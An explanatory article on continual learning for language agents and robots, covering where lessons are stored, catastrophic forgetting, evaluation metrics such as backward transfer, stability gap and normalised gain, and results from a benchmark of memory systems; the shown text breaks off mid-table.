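# Continual learning as a measure of progress in language models and robots

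## What continual learning means for a deployed model

Continual learning is the ability of an AI system to improve from a sequence of experience while keeping its existing useful abilities. Researchers have studied it in neural networks since the late 1980s and in robots since the 1990s. It has drawn much wider attention since companies began to deploy language models as agents, programs that carry out long pieces of work with software tools. An agent that does the same kind of job every day has an obvious opportunity to improve, but so far agents do so unreliably.

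A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The developer trains the model, freezes the weights, tests the result and releases it. Every copy runs on those same weights from then on. *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, by Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues, describes such a model as a snapshot of the world at the point of training. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes the effect on users. If a user explains something to a model in one conversation and then opens a second on the same topic, nothing carries over unless the system wrote notes for itself.

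### The update rule

One equation covers most of what people mean by learning after release. Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, a paper that introduces a test built from linked professional assignments, write it as

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights and s for the persistent state, meaning whatever the system keeps from earlier work outside its weights, such as notes, stored cases, conversation history and saved procedures. In a language agent, this state is part of the harness, the software around the model that runs its actions, stores its notes and selects its input. The letter e stands for new experience, which is the record of the agent's actions and their results, along with any feedback. U is the procedure that turns the old weights, old state and new experience into new weights and state. The subscript n counts updates, and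 a single update may use one failed query or a month of logs.

In a model with no memory, neither the weights θ nor the notes s change. When the weights stay frozen and the notes grow, U returns (θₙ, sₙ₊₁), so all the learning is in the notes. Most agents that learn anything today learn this way.

The equation does not require the new state to be better than the old one, so an agent that stores a wrong conclusion still satisfies it. The definition therefore needs the two aims that Zhao and colleagues attach to it: later work should improve, and useful earlier abilities should survive. Both are matters of degree, and a memory feature listed on a product page is not evidence that a model achieves either.

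### Four places to keep a lesson

*Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) measures continual learning with tasks like answering questions about a company's sales database. The agent sends repeated queries in SQL, the standard database language, to a database that is new to it, and has to adapt when the structure of the database changes. A household robot similarly has to adapt to an unfamiliar kitchen, because factory training cannot cover every kitchen. Its controller is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and instructions into movements. *Continual Learning* (Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues, 2023) quotes a director at a maker of robot vacuum cleaners who contrasted roads, which are fairly standard, with home interiors, which all differ.

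The quickest way for a deployed model to keep a lesson is to hold it in its current input, which is called in-context learning. Suppose that on Monday an analyst asks the database agent for revenue by region. The first answer is a hundred times too large because the table holds amounts in cents. The second still includes cancelled orders, which this company marks with status code 9. The analyst corrects both errors, and because the corrections stay in the conversation, the rest of Monday's answers are right even though no weight has changed. Similarly, after the robot opens three cupboards and finds the mugs in the fourth, it can go straight to the fourth next time, as long as the record of that search remains in its input.

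Only that session benefits. On Tuesday the analyst has to explain the cents again, and the robot opens the same three cupboards. The developer cannot solve this by letting the session run forever. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that performance can drop sharply as the input grows, even within the length that a model officially supports. Compaction makes room by automatically summarising a long history, but whatever it drops is lost for good, and it can easily drop a detail such as a status code.

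Notes and memories persist overnight. The agent writes "amounts in cents; exclude status 9" to a file, and the harness puts the file into Tuesday's input. The robot saves a map with labelled cupboards. Who benefits depends on who can read the store. The note helps one analyst if it is saved in their personal memory, or the whole company if it is saved in a shared folder. The map helps one household, and copying it to the robot next door would do harm because the neighbours keep their mugs elsewhere. Some lessons may also be hard to capture in a note. A sentence can record where the mugs are, but it is much less clear that one can convey how to pull open a sticking drawer.

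Some systems store the model's internal activations instead of text, which avoids translating the experience into words and back. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* treats this as a separate kind of memory, because it works only with the model that produced it and people can hardly inspect or edit it. The company can read and correct plain notes, and can still use them if it switches to a different model.

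A lesson can also go into the weights. The developer, or an automatic process, trains the model further on the logs of the database work until it handles cents and status 9 without consulting a file. The model then works faster and may generalise somewhat beyond the exact cases in the logs. If the new weights are in an adapter, a small detachable set of extra weights, one company can keep them to itself. If the training changes the shared weights, it changes every copy, including those that serve firms where status 9 means "delivered". Verwimp and colleagues note that privacy or a bad connection may force a robot's training onto the device itself, where memory and computing power are scarce. They add that the robot must not lose its object recognition or collision prevention as it adapts, which it could hardly relearn from one home.

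The next model release comes last. The developer collects feedback from many customers, trains a new version, tests it and ships it, perhaps months later. Every user of the new version benefits, though mainly from lessons that many customers share. The new model may be better at checking units in any database, but it will probably have learned nothing about status 9. Similarly, the new robot will recognise more kinds of cupboard but won't have learned which one holds the mugs.

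There is some disagreement about whether a new release counts as continual learning. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort systems by the first three places (input, external store, weights). They exclude new versions and fine-tuning that a user starts by hand, because neither is a continuous and automatic response to experience. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* also treats frequent releases as a release schedule rather than continual learning, and adds that nobody yet ships true online weight updates from user data at scale.

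*Real-time RL for Composer*, from the software company Cursor, makes that last claim harder to defend. It describes a loop for Cursor's coding model that collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' interactions with the current version, distils them into reward signals, adjusts all the weights and can release a new version every five hours. This meets Zhao and colleagues' definition, provided that the model improves and keeps its earlier abilities, because the loop runs on the product's own experience in use and the update rule allows one update to pool any number of interactions. It could also be called a very fast release schedule, since the weights stay fixed between versions. A yearly retraining on fresh web text is a much weaker candidate, because most of the new material is unrelated to the deployed system's own work.

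### Catastrophic forgetting, plasticity and stability

Weights are a convenient place to store a lesson, but developers freeze them partly because training a network on new material can erase what it learned before. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 experiment in which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on arithmetic in two stages. The network first learned the 17 single-digit addition facts that involve a one, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, until it got them all right. It then trained on the 17 facts that involve a two. Within five learning trials on the new facts, its score on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more trials it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network got none of the old facts right.

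People also forget, but rarely this abruptly. French compares the result with an experiment by Barnes and Underwood, who taught volunteers to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then taught them new adjectives for the same syllables. The volunteers lost the old pairs gradually. A large, abrupt loss of earlier ability caused by later learning is called catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference.

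The network forgets the ones because it stores everything in one shared set of weights. Training on the twos moves each weight in whatever direction reduces the error on the twos, and nothing holds it near the value that worked for the ones. French stresses that the problem is hard because this same sharing lets the network generalise. A table with a separate cell for each sum would never lose the ones, but it would be no help with any sum outside the table.

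Any memory has to balance plasticity, the ability to take in new things, with stability, the ability to keep old ones. Improving one often weakens the other, and catastrophic forgetting is the extreme case. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* traces the idea of a stability–plasticity dilemma to Grossberg's work in the 1980s, before McCloskey and Cohen showed how severely a network could forget.

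An update can make a model worse overall without causing catastrophic forgetting. Verwimp and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Lazaridou and others of a language model trained on news from 1969 to 2017. The model did worse on articles from 2018 and 2019, largely because they contained new names and words. The study measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text poorly. Further training on the new articles lowered perplexity by 10% on those two years but raised it by 5% on the earlier years, so the model was worse overall when every year counted equally.

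A safe way to update a model is to retrain it from scratch on all the old data plus the new. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to repeating driving lessons from day one to learn parallel parking. Retraining is slow and expensive, and the company with the sales database could not do it because the original training data belongs to the developer.

The 1989 numbers don't settle how serious forgetting is in today's large models. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that size and broad initial training have greatly reduced it. Its best evidence is that developers train a model in several stages with very different data, which would not work if each stage wiped out the last. The essay also cites findings that wider networks forget less, in part because there is less overlap between the changes that different tasks require. That seems right as far as it goes,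 but *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* warns that even a small round of further training can damage abilities that nobody thought to test. This matters for deployed products because developers can choose the order of their own training stages and check the results, but they can't choose the order in which customers' requests arrive.

A network can also suffer from loss of plasticity, which means that earlier training leaves it less able to learn later tasks. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* reports that common training techniques substantially reduce this loss, and that some researchers attribute it to the artificially sharp boundaries between tasks in experiments.

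Keeping the lessons in notes avoids damage to the weights, but even with frozen weights, the agent has to balance keeping old lessons against learning new ones. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* uses the term functional forgetting for cases where a record still exists but the search no longer retrieves it because newer entries outrank it. Notes can also become outdated through concept drift, a change in the environment that makes part of what the system learned out of date, such as the company starting to store amounts in whole euros or the household moving its mugs. If the agent keeps following its old note to convert from cents, every figure it produces will be a hundred times too small. But if it rewrites its notes at the first unexpected result, one mistyped query is enough to make it discard a correct rule.

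### Online learning, test-time training and recursive self-improvement

Continual learning overlaps with several related terms, and the update rule helps to separate them. In online learning, a system predicts, receives feedback, updates and predicts again as data arrives. A sales forecaster can do this well by following the latest week while retaining nothing from last winter. Continual learning also requires the system to keep what was useful from last winter. It doesn't require constant updates, so the database agent can revise its notes only on Fridays.

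In test-time training, a system builds a training objective from its current input and uses it to adjust its weights or a special adaptive memory. A robot might tune its vision this way in a badly lit kitchen. This becomes part of continual learning only if the robot carries the adjustment into later jobs instead of discarding it when the job ends. Bell and colleagues warn that the method requires extra computation after deployment, may miss a user's long-term preferences, and can lead to catastrophic forgetting when adjustments accumulate without careful management.

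Recursive self-improvement concerns U, the learning procedure. The database agent gains knowledge when it records that amounts are in cents. If it then finds that half its errors come from missing units and changes its note-taking routine to include units in every note, it has also improved how it learns. Zhao and colleagues use "recursive self-improvement" only for retained changes of this second type, which make later improvements better or easier to produce. An agent could therefore learn continually for years under a fixed routine without recursive self-improvement.

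Transfer learning and multi-task learning are easier to distinguish from continual learning. Transfer learning uses knowledge from an old task to learn a new one, without trying to preserve performance on the old task. In multi-task learning, all the tasks are available at once, so the model doesn't have to learn them in sequence.

### Whether a system with frozen weights can learn

On Tuesday, the database agent has Monday's file in its input and the same weights it had on Monday. It has learned under the broad definition, which Zhao and colleagues and Pacchiardi and colleagues share, but not under a narrower one that requires the weights to change. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explicitly distinguishes continual learning, which changes the weights, from remembering earlier chats or retrieving documents.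 Transformer draws the same distinction and compares a model with notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

The disagreement affects how to interpret a test result. Zhao and colleagues tested 17 combinations of model and harness on their assignments, all with frozen weights. This is a test of continual learning under the broad definition, but under the narrow one no learning could have taken place, whatever the scores.

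Continual learning also affects safety testing. The Oxford argument for the narrow definition is practical. Someone can delete a stored document that turns out to be harmful, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern once it has spread through the weights. Training for refusals and other safe behaviour is stored in those same weights, so updating them during deployment could weaken it. On this view, as long as the weights stay frozen, people are using the same model that evaluators tested. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply in effect that people use a whole system, whose answers depend on its accumulated state as well as its weights. Two copies of the same release can therefore behave differently if they have different histories, which an evaluation on release day doesn't cover.

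Both positions are sound because they answer different questions. Where a lesson is stored matters a great deal to someone who has to undo it, but much less to someone who wants to know whether the system is getting better, since the analyst gets the right revenue figure either way. The broad definition is therefore more useful for measuring progress. However, it can count anything with a memory as continual learning, so it needs a control. The agent can answer Friday's questions twice, once with the week's notes and once in a stateless run, where it meets each question with no memory of the others. If the two scores are the same, the notes have not measurably improved its performance on those questions.

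## How learning, forgetting and transfer are calculated

Comparing an agent's answers with and without its notes shows whether experience helped with one set of questions, but not how it affected older abilities. To measure that, an evaluator also has to retest the agent on earlier tasks. Researchers who train networks on one task after another have done this for years, and they calculate most of their measures from a single table of scores.

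### The score matrix

Suppose a model trains on questions about a company's sales database, then its stock database, then its payroll database. After each stage, an evaluator tests the model on all three, including any it has not trained on yet. R(i,j) is the score on task j after training on task i, here the fraction of questions that the model answers correctly.

| | Sales | Stock | Payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
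| After training on sales | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After training on stock | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| After training on payroll | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Before any of this training, the model scored 0.20 on each task.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, derive three measures from such a matrix. If T is the number of tasks, the final average score is the mean of the bottom row:

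final average = mean of R(T,j) over all T tasks

Here it is (0.60 + 0.75 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.75.

Backward transfer is the effect of later learning on earlier tasks. For each task except the last, the evaluator takes the final score and subtracts the score from just after the model trained on that task:

backward transfer = mean of R(T,j) − R(j,j) over tasks 1 to T−1

The score on sales fell from 0.80 to 0.60 and the score on stock fell from 0.85 to 0.75, so backward transfer is (−0.20 − 0.10) / 2 = −0.15. Payroll doesn't count because no training came after it.

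Forward transfer is the effect of earlier learning on later tasks. It is the score on each task just before the model trains on it, minus the untrained score b(j):

forward transfer = mean of R(j−1,j) − b(j) over tasks 2 to T

Before training on each task, the model scored 0.30 on stock and 0.25 on payroll. Forward transfer is therefore (0.10 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.075. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato took the baseline b from a network with random weights. A pretrained language model starts well above that level on many tasks, so its score before the first stage is a better baseline. With a random-weight baseline, forward transfer would include what the model learned in pretraining.

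Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, define forgetting as the drop from the best earlier score:

forgetting = mean of (highest R(i,j) for i < T) − R(T,j) over tasks 1 to T−1

In the example, scores peaked at 0.80 on sales and 0.85 on stock, so forgetting is (0.20 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.15. This is backward transfer with the sign reversed, because both scores peaked just after the model trained on the task. The two measures differ when a task's score rises during later training and then falls. Chaudhry and colleagues give the example of a model whose score on the first of four tasks is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after each successive task. Forgetting is 0.3, measured from the peak of 0.8, but backward transfer is only −0.2, because it is measured from the first score of 0.7.

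Using the best earlier score can overstate forgetting when tests are noisy. If a model's ability never changes but each test involves some luck, the best of ten earlier scores will usually be a lucky one. The formula then gives a positive value although the model forgot nothing. Larger test sets and repeated runs reduce this error.

The same matrix works for an agent that learns by adding to its notes while its weights stay frozen. Such an agent may also learn from the test questions, so the evaluator should test a copy and then discard it.

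These measures do not have standard names. In *Continual World*, Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) calculate a robot's forward transfer from the difference between areas under learning curves. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes this method.

### Low forgetting without much learning

A model that never changes has identical rows in its matrix, so its forgetting and backward transfer are zero. If it scored 0.75 on all three databases from the start, it would have the same final average as the model above and less forgetting, even though it had learned nothing.

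A system can also avoid forgetting by keeping its tasks apart. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested this on 20 handwritten-digit recognition tasks, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. One system used a separate small network for each task, with a twentieth of the usual hidden units. Later training did not change the earlier networks, so backward transfer was zero, but the final average accuracy was only 0.56. Their method, GEM, used one shared network, stored some old examples and adjusted any update that would increase the error on them. Its final average accuracy was 0.86 and its backward transfer was +0.05, which means the network got slightly better at old angles as it learned new ones.

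The definitions imply a simple relation that helps to interpret such results:

final average = average score just after learning + (T−1)/T × backward transfer

In the database example, the scores just after learning average 0.85. Adding two thirds of −0.15, or −0.10, gives a final average of 0.75. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also trained an ordinary shared network with no protection against forgetting. When it went through each task's examples five times instead of once, its final average fell from 0.53 to 0.43 and backward transfer fell from −0.08 to −0.40. By the same relation, its average score just after learning rose from about 0.61 to about 0.81. The extra training helped the network learn each new task but made it forget much more afterward.

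Chaudhry and colleagues pair forgetting with intransigence, which measures a failure to learn new tasks:

intransigence on task k = reference model's score on task k − R(k,k)

The reference model trains on the data from all the tasks so far at once. If it scored 0.93 on payroll, the example model's intransigence on that task would be 0.03. Negative intransigence means that learning the tasks in sequence worked better than learning them together. Holding the weights close to their old values usually reduces forgetting but increases intransigence, so a low value for one is hard to interpret without the other.

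The order of the tasks also affects the results. *Towards a robust experimental framework and benchmark for lifelong language learning* tested all 120 orders of five language tasks. Its main test uses the order with the most forgetting, 0.17, and the lowest final accuracy, 0.63. Over five random seeds, that order averaged 0.13 for forgetting and 0.68 for accuracy, which suggests that part of the original result was chance. An evaluator who tries only one order can't separate the effect of the learning method from the effect of the order.

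### Forgetting between tests

The matrix can have more rows than tasks if the evaluator tests more than once per task. Frequent tests can detect an ability that the model loses soon after it starts a new task and may recover before the next scheduled test. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, call this temporary loss the stability gap.

They found it by testing a network after every single update. The network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object in 20 groups of five. It used experience replay, a common defence against forgetting that stores a small sample of old examples and mixes them into later training. After the last group, its average accuracy was 32.9%. De Lange and colleagues then calculated the average minimum accuracy:

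minimum accuracy = mean, over earlier tasks, of the lowest score since the model finished training on that task

The measured minimum accuracy was 0.5%, so at some point after learning each group, the network had lost almost all ability to recognise it. The final average did not show this. Testing only every 1,000 updates raised the measured minimum to 3.6%, because those tests missed the lowest points.

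In the database example, the lowest recorded scores are 0.60 for sales and 0.75 for stock, so minimum accuracy is 0.675. If the sales score briefly fell to 0.10 during payroll training, minimum accuracy would drop to 0.425, but the final average, backward transfer and forgetting would stay the same. De Lange and colleagues also calculate worst-case accuracy, which combines minimum accuracy with the score on the current task, weighted by the number of tasks. With the same drop in the sales score, it would fall from 0.75 to about 0.58.

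They argue that replay does little when the task first changes. The network already handles its stored examples well, so they produce almost no correction to the weights, while the new examples produce large ones. The weights shift and performance on the old task collapses. The stored examples then produce large errors, and the network relearns them. On this account, replay preserves old abilities partly by restoring them after they are lost. De Lange and colleagues found similar gaps with several other methods, including some that penalise changes to important weights. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) cites later work that found the gap even when the network kept all its old data, and even when every task came from the same distribution.

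The gap grows when tasks are less similar. In another experiment, De Lange and colleagues trained a network on three sets of rotated digits. When they increased the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees, final average accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points, while minimum accuracy fell by 25.1 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%.

Language models show a similar pattern. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, trained a model with three billion weights on 50 billion tokens of medical text and tested it every 5 billion. Its average accuracy on four sets of medical questions fell over the first 5 billion tokens, then recovered and passed its original level. Its perplexity on medical Wikipedia articles fell steadily, so it was getting better at predicting medical text even while its answers got worse. Guo and colleagues suggest that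 early training damaged its ability to follow instructions, and they support this with the same dip and recovery on common-sense questions. An evaluator who tested the model only after the first 5 billion tokens would have concluded that medical training harms medical performance.

How much the gap matters depends on whether people use the model while it is still training. A developer who trains offline and releases only the finished version doesn't expose users to the drop in performance, but a robot that updates its weights while it works could become unreliable mid-job. De Lange and colleagues add that an attacker with some control over the incoming data could trigger such drops deliberately.

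Many studies test only between tasks, partly because frequent testing is slow. Hussain and colleagues saved time by testing after every 500 training examples on at most 1,000 questions per task. One experiment took 2 hours this way, compared with 51 hours on the full test sets.

### Learning curves

A deployed agent often has no separate training and test phases. The agent is scored on each job and also gains experience for the next one. Plotting the scores in order gives a learning curve, which shows how quickly the agent improves and how good it becomes.

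For example, one agent scores 0.2, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 on five equally hard jobs, while another scores 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. They finish level, but the faster learner did better work along the way. The area under the curve captures this. With one score per job, dividing the area by the number of jobs gives the average score, which is 0.52 for the faster learner and 0.40 for the slower one. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, use a version for networks that learn from small batches of examples:

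learning curve area = mean of Z(b) for b = 0 to β

Z(b) is the average score on a new task after b batches, and Z(0) is the score before any training on it. The learning curve area is the average of Z(b) from b = 0 to b = β. "Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM" recommends a small β because it focuses on models that learn from few examples.

Total reward is the same area without the division. Taylor and Stone (2009) point out in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* that, over a long enough period, a slow learner that ends slightly higher will overtake a fast one on total reward. Suppose the faster learner stays at 0.60 after the fifth job while the slower one improves to 0.70 and stays there. The slower learner catches up on total score at job 11 and leads from job 12 onwards. An evaluator can therefore change the winner by changing the length of the test. The best length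 matches how long the agent will be in use.

Another measure is how much experience an agent needs to reach a threshold. The faster learner reaches 0.5 on its second job and the slower one on its fourth. This measure is easy to understand and useful when an agent has to meet a minimum standard before people can rely on it. However, the comparison depends on the threshold. Both agents reach 0.3 on their second job, and the faster learner never reaches 0.7.

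Taylor and Stone also ask whether to count the time spent on earlier tasks. Suppose an agent practises on 30 old jobs and then needs 10 fewer jobs to master a new database. It has saved time only if it would have done the old jobs anyway. A company can therefore ignore the earlier time if its agent learned from normal work, but not if the agent did the old jobs as special practice.

Taylor and Stone describe a transfer ratio, which compares the areas under two learning curves by dividing the extra area due to earlier learning by the area without it. If the areas are 1,000 with earlier learning and 500 without, the ratio is 1.0. Adding 100 points to both areas reduces it to 0.83, although the agent has learned the same amount. Such ratios are therefore hard to compare between tasks that award points differently.

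A measure of speed can also change little when forgetting falls substantially. When Hussain and colleagues added experience replay to a language model, forgetting fell from 12.8 to 4.4 percentage points. The area under the curve of average accuracy on all tasks, which measures speed, rose only from 61.0 to 62.8, and the change was not statistically significant.

### Gain and normalised gain

A rising learning curve may only mean that the later jobs were easier. The stateless run solves this problem, because the same agent does the same jobs without the accumulated experience. If S is its average score with experience and B its average score in the stateless run, then

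gain = S − B

A hard job lowers both scores, so its difficulty largely cancels out. The evaluator can also plot the gain for each job to see when the experience began to help.

The largest possible gain depends on the starting point. An agent that already scores 0.95 can't gain more than 0.05. Normalised gain adjusts for this by dividing gain by headroom, the distance between the stateless score and the best possible score M:

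normalised gain = (S − B) / (M − B)

Normalised gain comes from education. Hake (1998) used it to compare 62 introductory physics courses whose students began with very different levels of knowledge. The average was 0.23 for traditional courses and 0.48 for courses with more interactive teaching. The baseline was a test before the course, because students can't forget what they learned and sit the final test again. A stateless run tests an agent without what it has learned, which makes it a better control. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses normalised gain in this way to compare language agents.

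For example, experience might raise a weaker agent's score from 0.40 to 0.55 and a stronger agent's from 0.80 to 0.85, on tasks with a maximum score of 1. The weaker agent gains 0.15 out of a headroom of 0.60, so its normalised gain is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25. The stronger agent gains 0.05 out of a headroom of 0.20, so its normalised gain is also 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25. In both cases, experience removes a quarter of the errors.

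Which agent is better depends on the purpose. A company choosing an agent for its accounts would prefer the stronger one, which makes a third as many errors even after both have learned. A researcher studying memory systems might be more interested in the weaker one, because its score rose three times as much. Total score alone would not show how much each agent improved, and it would rank an agent with no memory and a constant score of 0.88 above both.

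Gain has the opposite weakness, because a weak start raises it. Suppose the stronger agent is instructed to consult its notes first, and in the stateless run it wastes time looking for a file that isn't there. Its stateless score falls from 0.80 to 0.70, while its score with experience stays at 0.85. Gain triples from 0.05 to 0.15, and normalised gain doubles from 0.25 to 0.50, although the agent has learned nothing more. For any fixed final score below the maximum, a lower baseline increases both measures. The stateless run should therefore have instructions and tools that work properly without memory.

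Normalised gain is also less reliable when scores are near the maximum. If each average score has a standard error (a typical chance error) of 0.02 and the errors are independent, both agents' normalised gain of 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.04 for the weaker agent and 0.125 for the stronger one. The weaker agent has almost certainly learned something, but the evidence for the stronger one is borderline. Normalised gain is also more sensitive to the assumed maximum when scores are close to it. If a tenth of the questions have wrong answer keys, so that the real maximum is 0.90, the weaker agent's normalised gain rises to 0.30 and the stronger agent's to 0.50.

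Education researchers disagree about whether normalised gain removes the effect of the starting score. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, analysed tests from 4,551 students and concluded that normalised gain favours groups that start with high scores. They compared it with Cohen's d, which divides the gain by the spread of the scores instead of the headroom. McKagan, Sayre and Madsen (2016), in *Normalized gain*, cite a study of physics classes that found a similar link between starting score and normalised gain, and a later meta-analysis that found none. Cohen's d doesn't solve the problem for agents, because the evaluator would have to choose between the spread across jobs and the spread across repeated runs, which may be very different. It is safer to report the stateless score and the score with experience next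 to any normalised figure.

If bad notes reduce both agents' scores by 0.20, normalised gain is −0.33 for the weaker agent and −1.00 for the stronger one. The measure has no lower limit as the baseline approaches the maximum, so one bad result on an easy task can dominate an average.

The result can also depend on whether the evaluator averages the gains or the scores. Suppose an agent stays at 0.40 on one task and improves from 0.90 to 0.95 on another. Its normalised gains are 0 and 0.50, which average 0.25. If the evaluator averages the scores first, they rise from 0.65 to 0.675, a normalised gain of only 0.07. Averaging the scores first gives more weight to tasks with more headroom, while averaging the gains weights every task equally. McKagan and colleagues report that most education studies don't say which method they used.

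### Which number answers which question

| Question | Number | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| How good is the system now on everything it has met? | Final average score | Whether it learned or was already good |
| Did later learning help or harm earlier tasks? | Backward transfer | Improvements that later disappeared |
| How far has it fallen from its best? | Forgetting | That it may never have learned much |
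| Does earlier learning help before training on a new task starts? | Forward transfer | Faster learning once training starts |
| Can it still learn new tasks? | Intransigence | Damage to old tasks |
| How bad did old abilities get during learning? | Minimum accuracy | How long the drop lasted |
| How much good work did it do while learning? | Area under the learning curve | The final level, if the test is short |
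| How soon is it good enough to use? | Experience needed to reach a threshold | Progress above and below the threshold |
| Did its accumulated experience help? | Gain | A weak or badly designed stateless run |
| How much of the possible improvement did it achieve? | Normalised gain | The size of the improvement, and large errors near the maximum |

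## Testing language agents on sequences of related work

A stateless run can detect learning only if the jobs give the agent something to learn. Suppose a model can keep notes while it solves a series of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The notes will probably make little difference, because solving one problem rarely helps with the next. Asawa uses this example to explain why a researcher can't test continual learning by putting an existing benchmark's questions in a row. Designers of ordinary benchmarks want independent questions. On a sequence of such questions, a gain of zero could mean that the agent can't learn, or that there was nothing to learn.

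### Tasks in which experience should help

Asawa and colleagues designed Continual Learning Bench, released in June 2026, to avoid this ambiguity. Its six tasks are each a sequence of related problems, 301 in total.

| Task | Length | What the agent can learn | What earns points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels exist, including silent ones | Overlap between reported and real channels |
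| Code repair | 19 bugs | Layout and habits of two software projects | Few steps to a working fix |
| Patient survival | 20 datasets | Which traits predict survival across five studies | Better estimates than a simple average |
| Database questions | 40 questions | Table names, units and codes | Few queries before a correct answer |
| Poker | 120 hands | The fixed strategies of three opponents | Profit |
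| Sales forecasts | 12 years | Growth rates by product and city | Accuracy |

Each task had to meet three criteria. First, an agent's scores had to start well below the maximum, with a gap that general training alone couldn't close. Otherwise, a stronger model with no memory would look just like a good learner. Second, the problems had to share a structure that the agent wasn't told about, such as the layout of a codebase. Third, the early problems had to produce evidence about that structure, such as error messages or failed tests.

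The radio task meets the headroom criterion especially well. Transmitters fall silent for long periods, so an agent that sees only the current scan will miss some of them, however capable it is. All 12 systems scored about 0.22 out of 1 in their stateless runs. Asawa and colleagues contrast their approach with SkillLearnBench and LifelongAgentBench, which organise tasks around a predefined list of skills, such as particular database and command-line operations. Because these skills are general, a later model may already have them before the test begins.

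Two of the benchmark's designers checked each task, and two or three specialists then reviewed it. The specialists judged whether the work was realistic, whether knowledge from early problems would help with later ones, and whether the improvement would be large enough to measure. Each spent a little over two hours on a round of review, and the designers revised the tasks in response. These checks make it more likely that the tasks are learnable but do not prove it. The specialists thought that an agent could work out the pattern in the survival data, yet no system did. Scores from human participants would help settle such cases, and the company Snorkel AI is helping to collect them for some tasks.

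No agent could reach the maximum scores. On the database task, a perfect score requires 40 correct answers with no exploratory queries, even on the first question about an unfamiliar database. Normalised gain is therefore better for ranking systems than for estimating how far they are from the best possible learner.

### A database that changes halfway

The database contains Amazon products and reviews in three categories: electronics, office products and musical instruments. To make guessing hard, the designers shortened the column names, so the one for verified purchases is "vrf". They stored electronics prices in whole cents but the other prices in dollars, and added decoys such as an out-of-date average rating. The categories also have different sets of tables, so a query that works for one may fail for another.

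For each question, the agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries. A correct answer after q queries scores 1 − q/15, and a wrong answer scores 0. A correct answer therefore scores 0.67 if the agent needs five queries to find the right table, column and unit, and 0.93 if it remembers all three and needs only one query.

After question 20, a database migration makes some of the agent's knowledge out of date. Some changes cause obvious errors. For example, one table is renamed, so queries that use the old name fail. Other changes are harder to notice. Electronics gets a new column with updated prices, but the old column remains, so the agent's earlier query returns a plausible but outdated price. In the musical instrument reviews, 30% of the old timestamps disappear, which makes some counts too low. Unless the agent inspects the tables again, its only warning of these changes is that its answers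 start to come back wrong.

Gain can turn negative after the database migration if the agent keeps relying on what it learned earlier, because the agent in the stateless run has no outdated notes to mislead it.

Asawa and colleagues ran nearly every system five times with its accumulated experience, changing the order of the problems where the task allowed it, but made only one stateless run per task. They argue correctly that order can't affect a stateless run, but a model can still give different answers to the same question. Their error margins for gain leave out this variation. On the code task, GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI, had stateless scores between 8.1 and 10.0 out of 19, depending on the memory system around it. Either the memory system changed how the model worked even without memories, or the differences were due to chance. These differences are as large as many of the gains on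 that task.

### Memory systems and plain in-context learning

All the systems in the evaluation had frozen weights but differed in how they stored their experience. Plain in-context learning keeps the whole conversation in the model's input. The notepad system lets the model update a page of notes, which the harness inserts at the next step. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, while ACE updates a playbook of lessons after each problem. The evaluation also included Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, coding agents that keep one long conversation and compact it as it grows.

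Plain in-context learning with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest normalised gain, at 25.4%. Claude Code with the same model reached 23.9%, a difference well within the margin of error. ACE with GPT-5.4 gained only 8.6%, although it cost the most, at $62.80 for a full run, about twice as much as the top-scoring system. The best value was plain in-context learning with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which gained 16.4% for $7.60.

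These averages hide large differences between tasks. The published totals for each task imply the following normalised gains, in per cent:

| Task | Plain, Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Plain, GPT-5.4 | Mem0, GPT-5.4 | ACE, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 24 | 35 | 38 | 20 | 0 |
| Code repair | 23 | 6 | 7 | 27 | 18 |
| Patient survival | 7 | −13 | −2 | −3 | 13 |
| Database questions | 25 | 44 | 24 | 36 | 7 |
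| Poker | 3 | 7 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
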